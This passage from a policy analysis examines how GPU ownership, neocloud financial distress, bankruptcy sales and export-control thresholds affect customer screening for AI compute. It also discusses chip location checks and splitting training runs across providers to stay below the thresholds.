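Screening would take a much larger share of small owners' revenue. Suppose the smallest workable programme costs $500,000 a year, for two specialists and some software. If H100s rent for $2.74 an hour and customers use them 85% of the time, an owner of 50,000 H100s earns about $1 billion a year and spends 0.05% of it on screening. An owner of 500 earns about $10 million and spends 5%. The 2024 proposal was meant to limit this burden. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* notes that each company's programme would have depended on its size, products and risks. That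 would make the checks cheaper for small owners, but also weaker.

The new export rule would barely apply to such owners. A data centre with 500 H100s can't exceed a threshold of 760, even if it rents all of them to one Chinese company. If somebody split up a cluster of 10,000 H100s outside the United States and sold it to 14 unconnected companies, each in its own building, each could serve Chinese customers without crossing the threshold. The buyers would still have to comply with other limits, such as sanctions and country-specific licence requirements.

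| Who ends up with the chips | Coverage of screening | Cost of compliance | Power of private gatekeepers | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | High for rented chips; none for their own use | Very low per chip | High, because a refused customer has few alternatives | They screen their rivals |
| A few large neoclouds | High, if the law requires it | Low per chip | Moderate | They depend on the largest customers they screen |
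| Many small owners | Patchy; some fall below the thresholds | High per chip | Low, because a refused customer can try elsewhere | They need every customer's rent |

The row for small owners also shows why some people would welcome that outcome. A market with hundreds of owners would limit the damage if a government or a cloud company abused its power to cut off customers.

### Would a neocloud in distress lower its standards?

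A neocloud with 5,000 idle H100s loses about $10 million a month in rent. Suppose an unfamiliar company offers to rent them all and pay three months in advance, but is slow to explain who owns it. A healthy neocloud can wait for the answer, but one with an interest payment due next week might take the money and ask later. A struggling neocloud may also be tempted to cut compliance staff, since they bring in no revenue and the harm from losing them may not appear for years.

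Selling chips creates a similar temptation. A neocloud or lender might expect to recover half of what a server cost. Judging by the prices Ferreira found for export-banned servers in China, a smuggler would offer much more, probably through a respectable-looking middleman.

This argument rests on incentives and evidence from other industries, not on a documented case of a neocloud relaxing its checks. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that lower profits at American airlines were associated with more accidents and other safety incidents, especially at smaller airlines. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), found that workers were injured more often when their companies had more debt or lost cash flow. Screening customers resembles safety spending because it costs money now to prevent harm that may never happen. It may be even easier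 to neglect, since the people harmed by a bad customer are usually strangers to the company.

Distress also brings more supervision. Lenders ask for more reports, and a company in Chapter 11 needs the court's approval for unusual deals, so the most dangerous period is probably before it files. The danger depends on the cause of the distress too, because a neocloud can usually replace a suspicious customer with a reputable one during a chip shortage but may have no other customers in a slump.

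When the November rule cost Asian data centres their Chinese customers, some tried to find American tenants, as the US government would have wanted. The B300s that sellers offered that month are much harder to trace. The rule could itself push a weak data centre towards default if the centre depended on Chinese customers and failed to get a licence by February.

### Selling seized chips under export law

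US export controls apply to a chip whoever holds it, so lenders that seize a cluster abroad face the same limits as the company that lost it. Morrison Foerster notes that the new control covers later changes in use, even if the holder took no part in the original export. If lenders took over an empty data centre in Britain, they would need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

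A bankruptcy court can free the chips from old debts but can't exempt them from export law. The automatic stay doesn't prevent the government from enforcing its regulations. A buyer needs the Bureau's written approval to take over the bankrupt company's export licence. Export law also applies to lenders before any default, since it is illegal to finance, buy or sell goods knowing that somebody has exported them unlawfully or is about to.

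The November rule added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to, or changing hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts chips for companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in the United States, as long as the seller files certain reports. The table shows how the main rules apply to chips that a lender has seized.

| Where the chips are | Planned sale | Does the seller need a US export licence? |
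|---|---|---|
| Texas | To an American company that will use them there | No, though the seller can't ignore signs that the buyer will smuggle them abroad |
| Texas | To a company in China | Yes |
| Malaysia | To a Malaysian company | Yes, unless its ultimate parent is American |
| Malaysia | To an American company that will use them there for American customers | Generally no, but it must file reports |
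| Britain | To a British company that plans to serve Chinese customers above the threshold | Yes, if the seller knows about the plan |

How the controls apply to the seizure itself is less clear. They mostly concern who uses the chips and what for, and a seizure changes only the legal owner if the same engineers keep running the chips for the same customers.

If ZanKore installed its chips in Indonesia and later defaulted, these rules would require the banks behind its $3.1 billion loan to get a licence before selling the chips to another Indonesian company. The banks might have to choose between waiting for the licence, while the chips lost value, and accepting a lower offer from an American buyer. In the earlier example of a $1 billion cluster with $500 million of debt, a drop in the resale price from 50% to 40% of cost would cut the lenders' recovery from 90% to 72%.

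A buyer would also want to know about past customers. Morrison Foerster warns that, in the new rule, the Bureau makes contestable claims about whether earlier data centres could legally give Chinese companies remote access. A bidder for one of those sites might demand a lower price or a promise that the seller would cover any penalty.

### Conditions in loans, sales and rescues

Lenders could require neoclouds to screen customers without waiting for a new law. Loan agreements commonly require borrowers to obey sanctions and export rules, and Clifford Chance reports that lenders' checks on AI projects increasingly include export controls and foreign-investment rules. A stricter agreement could also require the neocloud to verify who owns any customer renting more than, say, 250 GPUs and to keep the records for several years. The same terms would have to bind any replacement operator, or the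 checks could stop when the lenders brought one in.

These conditions would work best while the neocloud still needed to borrow. Once the loan was made, the lender's main threat would be to demand early repayment, and it would be reluctant to do that over a dubious customer whose rent was covering the interest. CoreWeave's lenders have already changed a loan's terms when it suited them. A regulator can't rely on lenders to enforce a public safety rule against their own financial interest.

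A bankruptcy court can attach conditions to a sale, as one did in 2025 when the genetic-testing company 23andMe was selling genetic data on millions of people. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine the privacy risks, many states objected, and the buyer promised to keep to the company's privacy policy and let customers delete their data. US bankruptcy law provides for an ombudsman when a company sells personal data, but not when it sells AI compute. The Commerce Department would have to ask the court for screening conditions itself, and would have little time to do so if the sale were quick.

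The government would have more influence if it were paying for the rescue. It could require the company to screen customers for the life of the loan and to reserve some capacity for public research. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set a precedent by barring chipmakers that accepted its subsidies from significantly expanding advanced production in China for ten years. But most large neoclouds would probably find private money first, so rescue terms would cover only the companies that couldn't.

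Foreign-investment review covers a different risk, that a foreign owner gains control of the cluster. In the United States, a foreign bank's loan doesn't normally need approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment, even if American assets secure it. The committee will consider the loan once a default makes it likely that the bank will take control of the business. It can then block the takeover or set conditions, such as requiring American managers for the sensitive parts. The committee's powers mainly cover businesses, so they may not extend to a buyer who takes only the servers. Britain's equivalent law lets ministers review purchases of assets as well as companies.

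Location checks could help a government follow chips after a sale. A chip sends a signed reply to a server in a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the request and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that a server sold in Malaysia had moved to China, but not that somebody in China was using it remotely.

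*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes more ambitious devices that could check what a chip was computing without revealing the customer's secrets. Manufacturers can't build this hardware into chips they have already sold. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with it built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI after the manufacturer started work. Chips released by a neocloud failure in 2027 would therefore lack it. Changes to a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would be quicker. One version would stop the chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed its authorisation. This would be a powerful tool against smuggling, but would also let a single company or government shut down chips that others had bought.

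### Privacy, and training runs split among many clouds

Privacy is a serious objection to screening even if the cloud company never opens a customer's files. Billing records can show that a drug company has started a large project or that a lab is close to finishing a model. A government that collected these records from every provider would have a detailed view of the industry, and so would anyone who hacked it. The usual reply is that providers could keep most records themselves and report only customers above a high threshold, so a university renting 64 GPUs would never appear in a government database.

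A high threshold makes it easier to escape the checks by dividing a training run among several providers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this compute structuring. Each provider trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the copies occasionally exchange updates. This used to require a very fast network, but newer methods can cut the traffic by a factor of up to 500.

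Developers have already trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes. If each copy of the model sends one byte per parameter in each exchange, its traffic averages about 35 megabits per second, which many home connections can handle. A cloud company would have trouble noticing this traffic among the rest. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and internet addresses could still reveal a training run split across providers, but only if the providers shared information. They also found that work on screening was moving too slowly.

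Suppose someone wants to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. A cluster of 758 H100s, just below the new export threshold, would need more than ten years at 40% of peak speed. Fourteen such clusters could finish in about nine months if splitting the work didn't slow them down. The export rule adds together data centres that share work as a unified whole, so it might cover all 14. But an owner who didn't know about the other 13 would have no reason to apply for a licence.

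Low-communication training methods still require chips. Those 14 clusters would cost about $190 million to rent for nine months, so each provider would have a customer spending close to $14 million, and several might ask who owned that customer. Kryś and colleagues still consider export controls useful because they expect hyperscalers, which can adopt the same methods and have far more chips, to stay ahead. Models trained with these methods had performed worse than others of similar size, although the researchers weren't sure that the method was the cause.

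A bankruptcy that scattered chips among many owners would make it easier to split a run, because there would be more sellers and fewer would have staff to investigate a customer. The obvious response is to lower the threshold. At 100 H100s, the same run would need more than 100 separate providers, which would be very hard to arrange quietly. But cloud companies would then have to check many ordinary startups and university groups, and many of those companies would be small ones, for which the checks cost the most.
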